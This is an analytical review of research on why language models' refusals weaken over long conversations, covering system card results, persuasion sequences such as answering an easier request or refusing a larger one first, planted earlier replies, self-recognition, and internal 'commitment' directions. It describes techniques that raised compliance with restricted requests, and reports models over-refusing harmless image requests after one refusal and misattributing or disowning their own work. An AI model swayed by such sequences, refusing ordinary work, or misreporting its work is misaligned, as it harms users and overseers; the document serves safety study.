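OpenAI wrote in *Helping people when they need it most* (26 August 2025) that ChatGPT's safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges and that in long ones "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". In its example, ChatGPT correctly points to a suicide hotline when someone first mentions suicide, but after many messages gives an answer that goes against the safeguards. OpenAI gave no figures for how often this happened. Since the model's weights don't change during a conversation, "degrade" doesn't mean that the training is undone. OpenAI described failures of its classifiers as a separate problem, which usually arose because they underestimated how serious a message was.

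Two months later, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) announced an update to the default model, made with the help of more than 170 mental health experts. According to The Decoder, OpenAI put the updated model's reliability in longer and harder conversations at over 95%. The figure covers one policy area after an update aimed at that area, so it is weak evidence about refusals on other subjects.

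A model can miss a danger in a long conversation even if its refusals haven't weakened. Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026) reported on tests of six major models by the company Mpathic. The models mostly avoided dangerous answers to prompts about suicide, but they struggled when a risk was subtle or unfolded over a long conversation. In such a case there may be no single message that the model ought to refuse, and it has to put together hints from many turns. OpenAI has since given ChatGPT summaries of safety-relevant context from earlier conversations. It reported that this added history improved safe responses by GPT-5.5 Instant by 52% in cases of possible harm to others and by 39% in cases of suicide and self-harm.

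Developers now publish results from multi-turn tests in system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) describes two kinds. In the first, automated attackers adapt to the model's answers over several turns, and the model is tested without the classifiers that OpenAI uses in production. The model passes at a budget of n attempts only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them. The pass rate therefore falls as n grows, even if the model's refusals never erode. If a model resists each attempt with an independent probability of 98%, it resists all ten of ten attempts 82% of the time and all fifty of fifty 36% of the time. A falling curve on this test is therefore not evidence of erosion. GPT-6 Astra did better on the test than earlier OpenAI models.

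The second kind comes closer to measuring erosion. Simulated users hold extended conversations about mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm, and OpenAI scores every reply instead of only the last. GPT-6 Astra improved on its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, in all three areas. But the published score is the share of safe replies over whole conversations, so a model that fails at a steady rate could score the same as one that starts well and deteriorates. OpenAI already labels every reply, so it could presumably also publish the share of safe replies at each point in the conversation.

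Anthropic mostly compares its results with those of its own earlier models. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, also from September, covers one model released with two levels of safeguards. Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models, but did about as well as Mythos 5 over several turns. Performance on a first message and over a conversation can evidently change separately. Adding the safety instructions used on Anthropic's website improved both. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 performed similarly to Sonnet 4.6 over multiple turns but tended to raise concerns earlier in a conversation, which could matter a good deal if early concessions influence later replies.

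A change in scoring can also look like a change in the model. In Anthropic's multi-turn tests on suicide and self-harm, Claude Mythos Preview responded appropriately 94% of the time, compared with 64% for Claude Opus 4.6. But *Section 8*, an outside summary of the Mythos Preview system card, links the improvement to updated graders, so it is unclear how much of the 30-point difference reflects better behaviour.

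Outside tests of Google's models are less reassuring, although they cover older versions than Gemini 4. In *TAF-MED*, 96.2% of the conversations that Gemini 2.5 Pro began with a safe reply later turned unsafe, compared with 24.4% for xAI's Grok 4.3. The networking company Cisco found that Gemini 3 Pro was among the models that failed far more often over several turns than on single requests, while some other companies' models failed less often over several turns. More turns evidently don't always mean fewer refusals.

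A good result for one version of a model doesn't guarantee a good result for the next, either. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's November system card as saying that the company adjusted both models' refusal boundaries for high-risk requests after their resistance to attacks had declined. Anyone relying on a measurement of refusal erosion therefore has to repeat it whenever the model changes. Some services update their models without notice, and rerunning the cold baseline is the easiest way to detect this.

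## Changing the earlier reply to see whether it causes the next one

To test whether one reply causes the next, an experimenter can keep the final request the same, word for word, and change only what comes before it. This is easier with a model than with a person. Someone who has agreed to a small request can't undo that, so psychologists have to compare different people. A model can receive the same request hundreds of times after each history, always in a new conversation.

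But an earlier exchange makes the conversation longer, introduces a topic and gives an impression of the user, as well as containing a reply that complies or refuses. A comparison with the cold baseline therefore shows only that something in the history matters. To find out what, the experimenter needs histories that share some of these features but not all, such as an answer to a harmless question or a refusal on a different subject.

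Supplying one fixed earlier reply avoids the selection problem, but then the result may depend on the wording of a single text.

### Answering an easier request first

In the 2026 persuasion experiment mentioned earlier, Meincke and colleagues asked Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash for instructions for making six regulated substances. All three models reasoned before answering. The experimenters chose substances for which models in a pilot had sometimes refused and sometimes complied, so the results apply only to borderline requests. They wrote a persuasive version and a matched control for each of the seven techniques, and ran every combination 500 times.

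For one technique, the user first asked an easier question of the same kind, and the context included a full answer to it. Freedman and Fraser tried this foot-in-the-door sequence on householders. In the language-model test, it raised compliance with the harder request from 47% to 83%. The other six techniques raised compliance by about 12 points on average, so this one accounts for about a third of the overall 16-point rise.

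The effect appeared on all three models. According to Jordan, compliance rose from 26.2% to 86.1% on Gemini 3 Flash but by only 15.9 points on Haiku 4.5. The averages imply that Haiku started at about 82%, which left little room for a rise, so the smaller increase doesn't show that it was more resistant. Its odds of complying rose roughly tenfold, compared with fourfold for GPT-5 mini.

These results don't show what happens after a lapse. If the easier request was one the models normally grant, answering it broke no rule, and the precedent account doesn't clearly explain why the next refusal should weaken. The other accounts explain this better, because a full answer to a similar question sets a pattern for the model to continue and suggests that this kind of question is acceptable in this conversation.

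Another problem is that the control had no earlier turn, so the 36-point rise combines the effect of an earlier compliant reply with the effects of a longer conversation and related material in the context. Two other results help separate these effects, at least roughly.

- In the test of another technique, the user supplied the instructions for an easier substance and then asked for the harder one. Compliance was 24% in the control version and 31% in the persuasive one, both below the 47% for the request on its own. Related material in the user's message therefore doesn't seem to be enough. The user also presented the material as a favour, though, which may have had an effect of its own.
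- Jordan tested the same fixed version of GPT-5 mini. Answering a harmless question on the same topic lowered its compliance with a request for a damning opinion from 46.0% to 11.5%. So having answered *something* isn't enough either.

Together, these findings suggest that the model must already have answered a similar request. A direct test would keep the easier request and change only the reply to it, from an answer to a refusal.

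An earlier experiment, *Call Me A Jerk* (Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, 2025), tested GPT-4o mini, an older model that doesn't reason before answering. The model insulted the user on request 18.8% of the time, but 100% of the time after it had already used a milder insult. When the request was for restricted instructions, compliance rose from 0.7% to 100% after an earlier answer. But the model also complied with that request 47.9%, 85.4% and 99.9% of the time in three control versions written for other persuasion techniques, which included innocuous text and no earlier lapse. Since a few harmless sentences can raise compliance that much, the jump to 100% is weak evidence that the earlier answer caused it.

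Accounts of the 2026 experiment differ on where the easier answer came from. In the summary by Meincke and colleagues, the model complies with the easier request, whereas Jordan calls the compliance "scripted". For two other techniques in *Call Me A Jerk*, the experimenters had the model write its first reply once and then reused that reply in every conversation. It seems most likely that they did the same with the easier answers in 2026, which would make both descriptions accurate, but neither account confirms this. If they did, the model never had a chance to refuse the easier request, so selection can't explain the rise.

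### Refusing a larger request first

Jordan reversed the sequence, which psychologists call the door-in-the-face technique, in which someone makes a request so large that the other person refuses, then asks for less. In the original 1975 field experiment by Robert Cialdini and colleagues, this raised agreement to the smaller request from 16.7% to 50.0%.

Jordan wrote 60 questions with the help of models. Each asks for an opinion about which institution of a given kind, such as an advertising agency, most deserves a particular criticism. The larger version asks the model to rank every such institution, declare the ranking objectively correct, and say that anyone who disagrees is a fool or brainwashed. Nine models received each question ten times after each kind of conversation history. Two models from other companies labelled the final replies without seeing the earlier turns.

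The table shows how many percentage points each history moved compliance from the cold baseline. The last column comes from a separate comparison, whose baseline differs from the one shown by about two points at most.

| Model | Cold baseline | After answering a harmless question | After refusing a larger version | After refusing an unrelated request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 29.3% | −18.5 | +36.5 | +16.8 |
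| Opus 4.8 | 3.7% | −3.7 | +13.7 | +0.3 |
| Opus 4.5 | 6.5% | −6.2 | +25.8 | +10.7 |
| Sonnet 5 | 20.3% | −15.6 | +16.7 | −6.5 |
| Haiku 4.5 | 29.8% | −29.5 | −16.0 | −30.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 58.8% | −17.8 | −15.5 | −23.8 |
| GPT-5 mini | 46.0% | −34.5 | +5.2 | −12.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.7% | −24.0 | −23.0 | −25.8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 14.2% | −10.5 | −2.2 | −11.8 |

Refusing a larger version of the request made four Anthropic models more likely to comply with the next one, and made Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro less likely to. The changes for GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash could be due to chance. On 29 of the 60 questions, the same history made Opus 5 more likely to comply and Gemini 3.1 Pro less likely, although the two had started at similar rates, so the split isn't explained by the models reacting to different questions.

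Every model complied more often after refusing a larger version of the same request than after refusing something unrelated, though for GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro the gap was small enough to be chance. Jordan therefore distinguishes the effect of asking for less than before, which seems to raise compliance on most models, from the effect of having refused something, which lowers compliance on some models and raises it on others.

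The result for Opus 5 needs some care, because the model cleanly refused the larger request in only 57.5% of conversations. In many of the others it had already given part of the ranking, and in a few all of it. It then complied with the smaller request about 98% of the time, compared with 42.3% after a clean refusal:

0.575 × 42.3% + 0.425 × 98% ≈ 66%

Nearly two thirds of the model's compliant replies came after a larger request that it hadn't fully refused, so some of the apparent effect of refusing may come from having partly complied. Partial compliance probably doesn't account for most of the effect, though. When Jordan kept only the clean refusals and compared each question with its own baseline, compliance still rose by 33.7 points, or by 27.0 if every conversation counts equally. These figures are less certain than the main result because they depend on how the model happened to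 respond to the larger request.

The gain did not recur on requests from public test sets. Jordan tested requests that each model had sometimes refused and sometimes answered. No model became significantly more compliant after refusing a larger version, and Opus 5's compliance fell by 13.3 points. With only 30 requests, each tried once per history, the true change could be anything from a fall of 33 points to a rise of 7. A gain like the one on the opinion questions is still very unlikely.

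### What the refusal committed the model to

If Jordan is right that a model continues the policy its last turn stated, the effect of a refusal depends on the reason the model gave. When Opus 5 refused the opinion questions in a fresh conversation, it nearly always said that it lacked the knowledge to judge. If it declines the larger version on the same grounds, because nobody could rank every advertising agency objectively, it can still offer a single tentative opinion without contradicting itself. But if it declines to write a complete set of instructions because they could do harm, the same objection applies to a shorter set.

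This would explain why the two sets of requests gave different results. Among the refused requests from the public test sets, 91.7% of those the classifying models agreed on were for something the user could act on, such as instructions, code or a message to send. None of the opinion questions were requests of this kind.

A comparison across six models supports the same conclusion. After the model had been asked for more, compliance rose by 20.5 points on requests for opinions or explanations and fell by 11.7 on requests for usable material. But the comparison ran each request only once per history. When Jordan pooled all the opinion and explanation requests from the test sets, the gain was 6.4 points and could have been due to chance. The evidence is therefore stronger for a difference between the two kinds of request than for a gain on either.

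Jordan also rewrote 265 refused requests for usable material as requests for an explanation of the same topic. In new conversations, the models answered 263 of them every time, so the kind of answer requested strongly affects whether a model refuses. Because these conversations had no earlier turn, they can't show whether a model relies on an earlier refusal.

More direct evidence would have to come from the wording of the refusals. Opus 5 ended 90.1% of its replies to the larger request with an offer to do something else, compared with 66.2% for Haiku 4.5. Across the models, the smaller request was granted much more often when the model had already made an offer that covered it. But this link disappeared once Jordan accounted for the kind of request and whether the model had really refused the larger one. No model granted a request for usable material after making a matching offer, though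 there were only five such cases. Jordan's suggestion to plant the same refusal with and without an offer would be a fair test, but planting refusals that give different reasons would be even better, because the explanation depends on the reason.

This explanation is closest to the continuation account, except that the model continues a stated position and not just an alternation of requests and refusals. It could also fit the self-image account if the model takes the refusal as a sign of what kind of assistant it is. It doesn't require the model to forecast anything, and it doesn't explain why refusing an *unrelated* request made Opus 5 more compliant. Jordan suggests that an extreme request makes the next one look reasonable by contrast, which is a version of the situation account.

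### Does keeping a rule strengthen it?

If a lapse weakens a rule by making later refusals seem less likely, a refusal should normally strengthen it. A drinker who stays sober tonight has more reason to expect to stay sober next time, and so more to lose by drinking. But Opus 5 and Opus 4.5 complied more often after a refusal, even when the refusal concerned an unrelated subject.

Ainslie's theory can accommodate this, but only with an extra assumption. In the theory, a rule is protected by the gap between what one forecasts after keeping it and what one forecasts after breaking it. Suppose that before any refusal, a model expects to refuse later requests 90% of the time if it refuses now and 15% of the time if it complies. After one refusal it becomes more confident, and the figures rise to 95% and 60%. The gap has shrunk from 75 points to 35, so complying "just this once" now seems safer.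 Smoking today would likewise seem safer to the smoker whose angel promises that she will never smoke again after today. But if confidence can either raise or lower compliance, the theory fits any result until someone measures the forecasts, and Jordan measured only the replies.

In the models whose compliance fell after a refusal, it also fell after they answered a harmless question, which neither keeps a rule nor breaks one. The harmless answer lowered compliance by 29.5 points and the unrelated refusal by 30.5 on Haiku 4.5, by 24.0 and 25.8 on Gemini 3.1 Pro, and by 10.5 and 11.8 on Gemini 3 Flash. Compliance on Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro fell almost to zero in both cases, so a stronger effect of refusing couldn't have shown up there. Still, there is little evidence here that a refusal affects the next reply differently from a harmless answer, and so little support for the precedent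 account.

The opinion questions may also be a poor test for a personal rule. Two models classified Opus 5's 60 cold refusals and agreed that 53 rested on a lack of knowledge. There were none that both classified as objecting that the request itself was wrong. A model that declines because it would be guessing isn't obviously resisting a temptation, so this experiment doesn't meet one of the conditions for Ainslie's mechanism. The result is evidence against the general idea that refusals strengthen later refusals, but it is weaker evidence about requests that a model considers harmful.

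### When refusals persist

Refusals on such requests seem to persist. Jordan cites a 2025 study by Singhania and colleagues in which simulated attackers succeeded in 54.7% of conversations overall but in only 6.6% of those that began with a refusal. The requests a model refuses at the start are probably those it would keep refusing anyway, which could account for much of that difference. Wei and colleagues avoided this problem in 2023 by inserting made-up refusals into the context. Attacks then succeeded less often, so the inserted refusals evidently caused later ones.

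After refusing one request, a model can also refuse harmless, unrelated ones. DeVilling (2026), in *The Violation State*, ran 40 conversations by hand on ChatGPT's website, which was then using GPT-5.1. In 30 of them, DeVilling uploaded a copyrighted photograph of a room and asked ChatGPT to remove the watermark, then asked for a new picture of the room that didn't copy the photograph. ChatGPT refused both requests. DeVilling then asked for four unrelated pictures: a kitchen, a bedroom, an abstract pattern and a coffee cup. ChatGPT refused 116 of these 120 requests. In the other ten conversations, which began with the unrelated requests, it refused none of the 40. It fulfilled a request for a short computer program in every conversation.

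The refusals may not have come from the language model, even though they look like the result of a rule that has become far too strict. A separate filter that keeps a record of the conversation, or reads all of it, could block every later picture and leave text alone. ChatGPT sometimes offered to make a clean version of the photograph and then refused when DeVilling accepted, which would make sense if one program wrote the offer and another blocked the picture. In 13 conversations ChatGPT gave the earlier requests as the reason for the block, but a model can produce an explanation without having access to the actual reason.

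The comparison also doesn't show whether the refusals or the photograph mattered, because the control conversations lacked both. The photograph alone might have triggered a filter. Uploading it with an innocent question, such as what colour the walls are, would have separated its effect from that of the refusals. A personal rule should also apply to similar cases, and a coffee cup has so little in common with a watermark that the result is poor evidence that the earlier refusals set a precedent, whichever program produced it.

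### Errors that lead to more errors

The same design produces a similar pattern in a task that involves no refusals. Sinha and colleagues, whose work on arithmetic came up earlier, gave models a list of words, each paired with a number. At every turn, the model had to look up some of the words and update a running total. They then wrote histories with different shares of wrong answers and compared accuracy at the same point in the conversation. The more errors the history contained, the more likely the model was to make another. They call this *self-conditioning*, and it also occurred in larger models.

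*Contextual Drag* (2026) extended the finding to harder reasoning problems. Across 11 models and eight kinds of task, a failed attempt in the context lowered performance by 10% to 20%, and the errors in new attempts tended to be similar in structure to those in the failed one. Telling the model that the earlier attempt was wrong didn't fully remove the effect.

A wrong total offers no immediate reward, so there is no temptation and no rule to protect. The precedent account can't explain these results. The situation account has trouble explaining them too, since an attempt the model identifies as wrong shouldn't serve as a guide. The continuation account explains them easily. The results show that one failure in the context can make another more likely without anything resembling Ainslie's mechanism, so the same pattern in refusals isn't by itself evidence for that mechanism.

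Refusals may fail for a different reason than sums do. Sinha and colleagues found that models which reason before answering were largely free of self-conditioning on their task. But the three models in the 2026 experiment by Meincke and colleagues all reasoned before answering, and an earlier answer still raised their compliance by 36 points. If the two effects had a single cause, reasoning should have weakened both. The difference might arise because a model that reasons can recalculate a total from the original numbers and ignore the faulty history, but has no such independent check for a borderline request. Whether to grant the request depends partly on who is asking and what the conversation is for, and the earlier answer is part of the little evidence the model has about either.

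## Testing whether it matters who wrote the earlier reply

A drinker loses confidence in herself when she drinks, not when someone else does. Similarly, the precedent and self-image accounts require the model to treat the earlier reply as its own, but the continuation account does not.

The actual author of a reply in the context is whoever produced the words, and the apparent author is whoever the context names or implies. Inserting a reply the model didn't write into the model's turn changes only the actual author. Moving the text into the user's turn, or adding a line that credits it to another assistant, changes the apparent author.

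A planted lapse can still look like the model's own, so only a change of apparent author really tests the precedent and self-image accounts.

### The dispute over GPT-4o

The best-known argument about authorship concerns opinions, not refusals. In *Kernels of Selfhood*, Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o the induced-compliance test from research on cognitive dissonance. In each of 150 conversations, the model wrote one essay that praised Vladimir Putin, criticised him, or discussed the normal distribution. The researchers then told the model that the next task was unrelated and asked it to rate Putin on four seven-point scales, giving its true view regardless of the essay.

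The ratings still shifted in the direction of the essays, to about one standard deviation above the control group's after a favourable essay and about one below after a critical one. According to Harvard Gazette's *Can AI be as irrational as we are or even more so* (2025), the rating of Putin's overall leadership was 1.5 points higher after a favourable essay than after a critical one.

A second experiment, with 900 conversations, varied how the researchers asked for the essay. They either told GPT-4o which kind to write or said that it could choose freely but that one kind would be more useful to them. The table gives the average ratings in standard deviations.

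| Essay | Ordered | Offered a choice |
|---|---|---|
| Praising Putin | 0.85 | 1.24 |
| About the normal distribution | −0.10 | 0.01 |
| Criticising Putin | −0.91 | −1.08 |

The gap between the favourable and critical essays was 1.76 when GPT-4o was told which essay to write and 2.32 when it had a choice, so about three quarters of the effect didn't require a choice. Lehr and colleagues accept that this part could be a "context window effect", in which praise in the context makes more praise likely. But they argue that such an effect shouldn't depend on whether the model had a choice, and they take the remaining quarter as a sign that GPT-4o has something that functions like a human self. To check whether the model had written better essays when it had a choice, they had another model rate the essays. Adjusting for those ratings barely changed the result.

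Cummins, Elson and Hussey (2025), in *Cognitive dissonance in large language models is neither cognitive nor dissonant*, repeated the first experiment three times. Each time, either GPT-4o wrote the essay or the user supplied it. They used the chat website, then the API, and finally a single long message with labels showing who had written each part. Ratings moved towards the essay's position in every condition, even when the user had supplied all the text.

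The model's ratings can therefore shift even when it didn't write the essay. Authorship could still affect the size of the shift, even if the direction is the same. The two conditions may also shift the ratings for different reasons. A user who supplies an essay praising Putin looks like an admirer, so the model may shift its ratings to agree with the user.

Cummins and colleagues also object that "context window effect" doesn't name a rival explanation, because everything a model does depends on its context. That seems right. All four accounts of why refusals fail involve the context, but they differ over which of its features matter, such as who wrote the earlier reply.

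In their *Reply to Cummins et al* (2025), Lehr and colleagues say that new data "invalidate" the evidence about authorship, and that they claimed only that GPT-4o mimics dissonance, not that it is sentient. If the model's own essays do shift its ratings more than a user's essays do, authorship matters to some degree. But that wouldn't establish anything like a self, because post-training treats the assistant's words differently from the user's, and this alone could explain the larger shift.

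Cummins and colleagues didn't retest the effect of choice, so their results don't count against it. But the evidence for it comes from one model, one topic and one way of offering the choice. Models can be very sensitive to wording, so the phrase about choosing freely might have produced the effect without any notion of agency. An experimenter could check this by keeping the same essay in every conversation and varying both the wording of the request and the apparent author. If offering a choice strengthens the essay's effect even when someone else apparently wrote it, the model isn't drawing a conclusion about its own free act.

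It is also odd to call the pattern humanlike, because when 39 laboratories ran a similar test on people, the freedom to refuse made no difference. GPT-4o behaved the way textbooks say people do, not the way people in that study did. The model may have learned the textbook account from its training data, which would be another case of imitation.

GPT-4o had no series of later choices to protect in these experiments, so they bear on the self-image account but not the precedent account. A test of refusals could still borrow the comparison between ordered and free choices. If a lapse shapes the model's view of its own character, a lapse that followed an order should have less effect than one the model could freely have declined.

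### Do models notice planted replies?

Planting a lapse is a less useful test if the model can tell the lapse isn't its own. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, studied this with trivial preferences, such as whether a model would pick indie games or blockbusters. They kept only the questions a model answered the same way in seven rewordings. Then they planted an argument for the other option, either in the model's reasoning, at the start of its answer, or as a complete earlier turn. Afterwards they asked the model whether someone had inserted any of its text.

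Claude Opus 4.5 detected between 9% and 35% of these insertions, depending on where they were, and raised no false alarms about its own text. Detection depended heavily on how the researchers asked, and with the most effective method Opus 4.5 detected 95% of the planted reasoning. But it rarely raised the subject unprompted. When the researchers planted turns in ordinary conversations and asked 14 models to continue, only Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 ever remarked on them.

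A model can also resist a planted reply without detecting it. When the planted text was a complete earlier turn, Opus 4.5 returned to its usual preference in 28% of trials while still identifying the turn as its own. It identified the turn as planted but went along with it anyway in only 4%. An unfamiliar style mainly increased detection, and a clash with the model's preferences mainly increased resistance.

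A planted lapse nearly always clashes with what the model normally does. If the model then refuses the next request, it may be returning to its usual behaviour, whether or not it treats the lapse as its own. So if a planted lapse has little effect, that is weak evidence that authorship matters.

Models may also disown a reply because it is bad. Wang and colleagues showed Opus 4.5 a set of transcripts in which the assistant had already begun seriously harmful actions, and it denied writing the assistant's turns in 88% of them. Those denials were correct, but the researchers had no misconduct by Opus 4.5 for comparison, so it might have denied its own misconduct too. On programming tasks, GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini were more likely to claim successful work as their own than unsuccessful work. If a model disowned its real lapses in the same way, those lapses couldn't serve as precedents. Ainslie's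 drinker similarly keeps her confidence by never admitting that she lapsed.

Many models can't identify who wrote the message they have just read. *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?* (2026) tested 25 models by asking whether the previous message came from the assistant, the user or the system. Only seven met the threshold for recognising their own messages, which was answering "you" at least 10 percentage points more often for them than for anyone else's.

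A model might still respond to authorship in ways it can't report. Asvin G. and Lindsey found that models spread their probabilities less widely when reading their own text. This was still true when the models were asked to write as a pirate or a scientist and each model's text was compared with another model's text in the same role. But when one model read text it had written in a different role, the spread grew. The researchers suggest that the effect depends partly on how likely the model finds the text and partly on how familiar that kind of text is from training. A planted reply might therefore affect the model much as a real one would, if the model could easily have written it.

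The simplest way to avoid these problems is to use the model's real lapses as the earlier replies. If a model prints the lyrics in 14% of fresh conversations, an experimenter can save those replies and put one in each test conversation as the earlier turn. Because the model wrote them, their style wouldn't suggest a different author. In half the conversations, the experimenter would add a line stating that a different assistant had handled the first request. In the other half, the experimenter would add a line of similar length that doesn't mention authorship, so that both halves contain extra text.

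### The same words under another name

No experiment described here has done this with refusals, but several have changed the apparent author of an opinion or a factual answer.

Wang and Koch (2026), in *Beyond Sycophancy*, put 78 moral dilemmas to eight models and recorded each answer on a seven-point scale. They then presented each dilemma again with a different answer, which they attributed to an earlier reply by the model itself, the user or another AI. Answers presented as the models' own generally influenced them more.

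This supports the self-image account, because only the attribution changed. But the models were answering questions that asked for their own judgment, so it was reasonable for them to give some weight to what they had apparently thought before. Someone who asks for restricted information isn't asking for the model's opinion, so an earlier reply may not carry the same weight.

The distance between the planted view and the model's own may matter too. In another experiment, Wang and Koch gave the models arguments for a different position. The models typically moved 30% to 50% of the way towards that position if it was at most two steps from their original answer, but moved only 7% to 24% of the way if it was four or more steps away. A planted reply far beyond anything the model would normally write might likewise have less influence than a mild lapse.

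The label seems to matter much less for factual answers. *Labels, Sources and Routes* (2026) showed models the same proposed answer and credited it either to the model itself or to another assistant. Across 40 model versions, answers labelled as the model's own were rated only 0.10 points more reliable on a seven-point scale. When the proposed answer was wrong, the models corrected it every time under both labels. Because they corrected every wrong answer, the test couldn't have detected a small effect of the label on correction, but it would have detected a large one.

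Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026), in *Pigeonholing*, compared the effects of text in the assistant's turn and text in the user's. They asked GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to take a side on 56 controversial claims. Without any prompting, the models departed from their usual side less than 5% of the time. This rose to 18% when the user supported the opposite side, and to 28% when the opposite side appeared as the model's own earlier reply. On maths problems, however, a wrong answer cut accuracy by similar amounts, 37% in the assistant's turns and 39% in the user's.

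The experimenters had written or selected these earlier replies, so the models were not sticking to positions they had taken themselves. Nam and colleagues tested seven small open models on difficult multiple-choice science questions. They picked one of the three wrong options at random and inserted it as the assistant's answer in several earlier turns. If the insertion had no influence, a third of the model's wrong answers would match it by chance. After two such turns, 45% to 87% of the wrong answers matched, and after ten turns, 75% to 99% did.

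A model can evidently repeat a mistake that it didn't make and wasn't even likely to make, as the continuation account predicts. The self-image account could still be right, because the wrong answers appeared in the model's own turns, but it doesn't obviously explain why a claim about one's character should favour option C over option B.

Another way to vary the author is to give a model a different model's words without a label. In *More than Independent* (2026), models played a coordination game after reading notes written by the same model or a different one. Notes by Google's Gemma had the most influence on every reader, Gemma included. Once the researchers allowed for how persuasive each writer was in general, readers responded no more to their own model's notes than to other models'. If Gemma had been the only reader, the influence of its notes would have looked like a preference for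 its own words. Gemma was also the only model that could recognize its own notes at all, and it did so weakly, claiming to have written 37% of its own notes and 19% of the others'.

Results from AI agents, which use software tools to carry out tasks, are harder to interpret. Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, saved 319 tasks at a point where an agent had entered a wrong value, for example in a weekly plan. Two other models then took over, and the researchers measured what share of the next few entries were correct at the end. A note in the user's turn that pointed out the error and gave the correct value raised this share to 66%, compared with 51% after an empty note. When the researchers rewrote the agent's own action so that it appeared to have entered the correct value, the share fell from 50% to 44%, because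 the plan still contained the wrong one.

The same correct value helped when it appeared in the user's turn and hurt when it appeared in the agent's. Authorship may not explain the difference, because the two versions also differed in whether they were true and whether they implied that work remained. Pakhomov and colleagues list the apparent author among the things their control did not match, and they found no earlier study whose control did. They also mention evidence that some older models catch an error more often when it appears to be the user's, which would have favoured the note.

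The result is still hard to reconcile with the simplest form of the continuation account. If the model only copied what it saw, it should have done better with the right value in its history, but it did worse. The model may have inferred from the history that the entry the researchers had rewritten was finished, which is the kind of inference the situation account describes. That can't be the full explanation, because more of the decline was in other entries.

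These experiments suggest that the apparent author matters more for opinions than for questions with a right answer. Borderline requests may be closer to opinions, because whether to comply is a matter of judgment, so the factual tasks don't rule out an influence of authorship on refusals. Any such influence could be small, though. In Nam and colleagues' test, the user's opinion moved the models more than half as far from their usual side as an opinion that appeared to be their own.

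### Hiding the earlier replies

An experimenter can also leave the model's earlier replies in place but stop the model from using them. Attention determines how much the model draws on earlier tokens when it processes each token, and masking a reply blocks attention to it.

*The Cost of Conversation* (2026) tested this on models that answer questions about videos while the user explains the task over several turns. Hiding the models' earlier replies, but not the user's messages, raised the accuracy of the final answer by 6 to 12 percentage points across six set-ups. Evidently, the models had been relying on their earlier replies, and this had made their final answers less accurate overall.

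Length doesn't seem to be the reason. *Same Evidence, Different Answers* replaced each earlier reply with a neutral acknowledgement of the same length and kept the user's messages and the turn markers. The model's predictions moved closer to those it made when it received the whole problem in one message. Masking only the passages in which the model had committed to an answer helped mainly where it was about to repeat an earlier mistake. The real conversations annotated in *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* are consistent with this, since the most common fault there was persisting with an earlier reply after the user had corrected it or added details.

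These results show that the content of earlier replies influences the next one. But masking a lapse, like deleting the history, can't show which of the four accounts is right. Masking should also cover only the lapse, because masking every reply would remove the model's earlier refusals, which in some models also affect the next reply.

### A direction for commitment

Armstrong studied what an earlier answer changes inside the model. The experiment used 22 open-weight models and 120 subjects, such as chess, with six yes-or-no questions per subject. Armstrong paired each question with every other question about the same subject, in both orders, which gave 30 pairs per subject and 3,600 in all. The model answered as if it were a randomly chosen adult in an opinion survey. Armstrong inserted either "Yes" or "No" as the model's answer to the first question ("Is chess a sport?") and measured its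 answer to the second ("Is chess physically demanding?"). The two versions of each conversation differed by a single token.

The *coupling* between two questions is the change in the log-odds of answering yes to the second:

coupling = log odds(yes, after "Yes") − log odds(yes, after "No")

Suppose the model answers yes to the second question 70% of the time after an inserted "Yes" and 40% of the time after an inserted "No". The log-odds are ln(0.7/0.3) = 0.85 and ln(0.4/0.6) = −0.41, and the coupling is the difference, 1.25. The odds of a second yes are therefore 3.5 times as high after an inserted "Yes" as after an inserted "No". A coupling of zero means the first answer made no difference, and a negative coupling means a first yes made a second yes less likely.

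In 15 of the 22 models, most pairs had a negative coupling. Some of these make sense, since a person who calls chess a sport might be less inclined to call it mainly a hobby. A model that simply repeated its last word would show only positive couplings, so if the continuation account explains these answers, the pattern the model continues must involve what the answers mean.

To find how the model stores the first answer, Armstrong compared its activations at the answer token after "Yes" and after "No". The activations at one token are a long list of numbers, and subtracting one list from the other gives a *direction* for each question. The more similar two questions' directions were, the more positive their coupling tended to be, with rank correlations between 0.43 and 0.85 depending on the model.

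Averaging over many questions gives one shared direction for each model. Armstrong then removed it over a range of the model's layers, the successive stages of its processing. If h is the list of activations, u is the direction scaled to length one, and m is the average amount of that direction in ordinary text, the change is

h → h − (h·u − m)u

This intervention sets the activations' component along the shared direction to m, whatever the first answer was, and leaves the rest unchanged. In every model, at most 17% of the coupling remained, compared with at least 75% after removing a random direction. A single direction therefore accounts for most of the first answer's influence, even across unrelated subjects.

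The effect of that pattern on the second answer is much less consistent. Armstrong added a fixed amount of the shared direction and recorded which way the second answer moved. In three models that had only been pretrained, the addition pushed the answer the opposite way for 0%, 0% and 21% of questions. In versions of the same models trained to follow instructions, the figures were 14%, 49% and 43%.

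The role assigned to the model can also affect the coupling. In Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, a small model from Alibaba, 12% of pairs had a positive coupling when the opening instructions described a survey respondent, compared with 81% when they described a helpful assistant. The other five models Armstrong checked this way showed no such reversal. Finding where a model stores its earlier reply therefore won't show whether that reply makes the next refusal more or less likely.

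Armstrong calls the effect "self-commitment", but the experiment doesn't show that it matters whether the model itself gave the earlier answer. The inserted answer always appeared in the model's own turn and was never compared with the same word from the user or another assistant. The shared direction might represent that someone answered yes, regardless of who. It also seems to include a more general tendency to say yes or no. Even with the gentlest version of the removal, two small Qwen models reversed more than a third of their answers to questions asked without any earlier answer.

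### From survey answers to refusals

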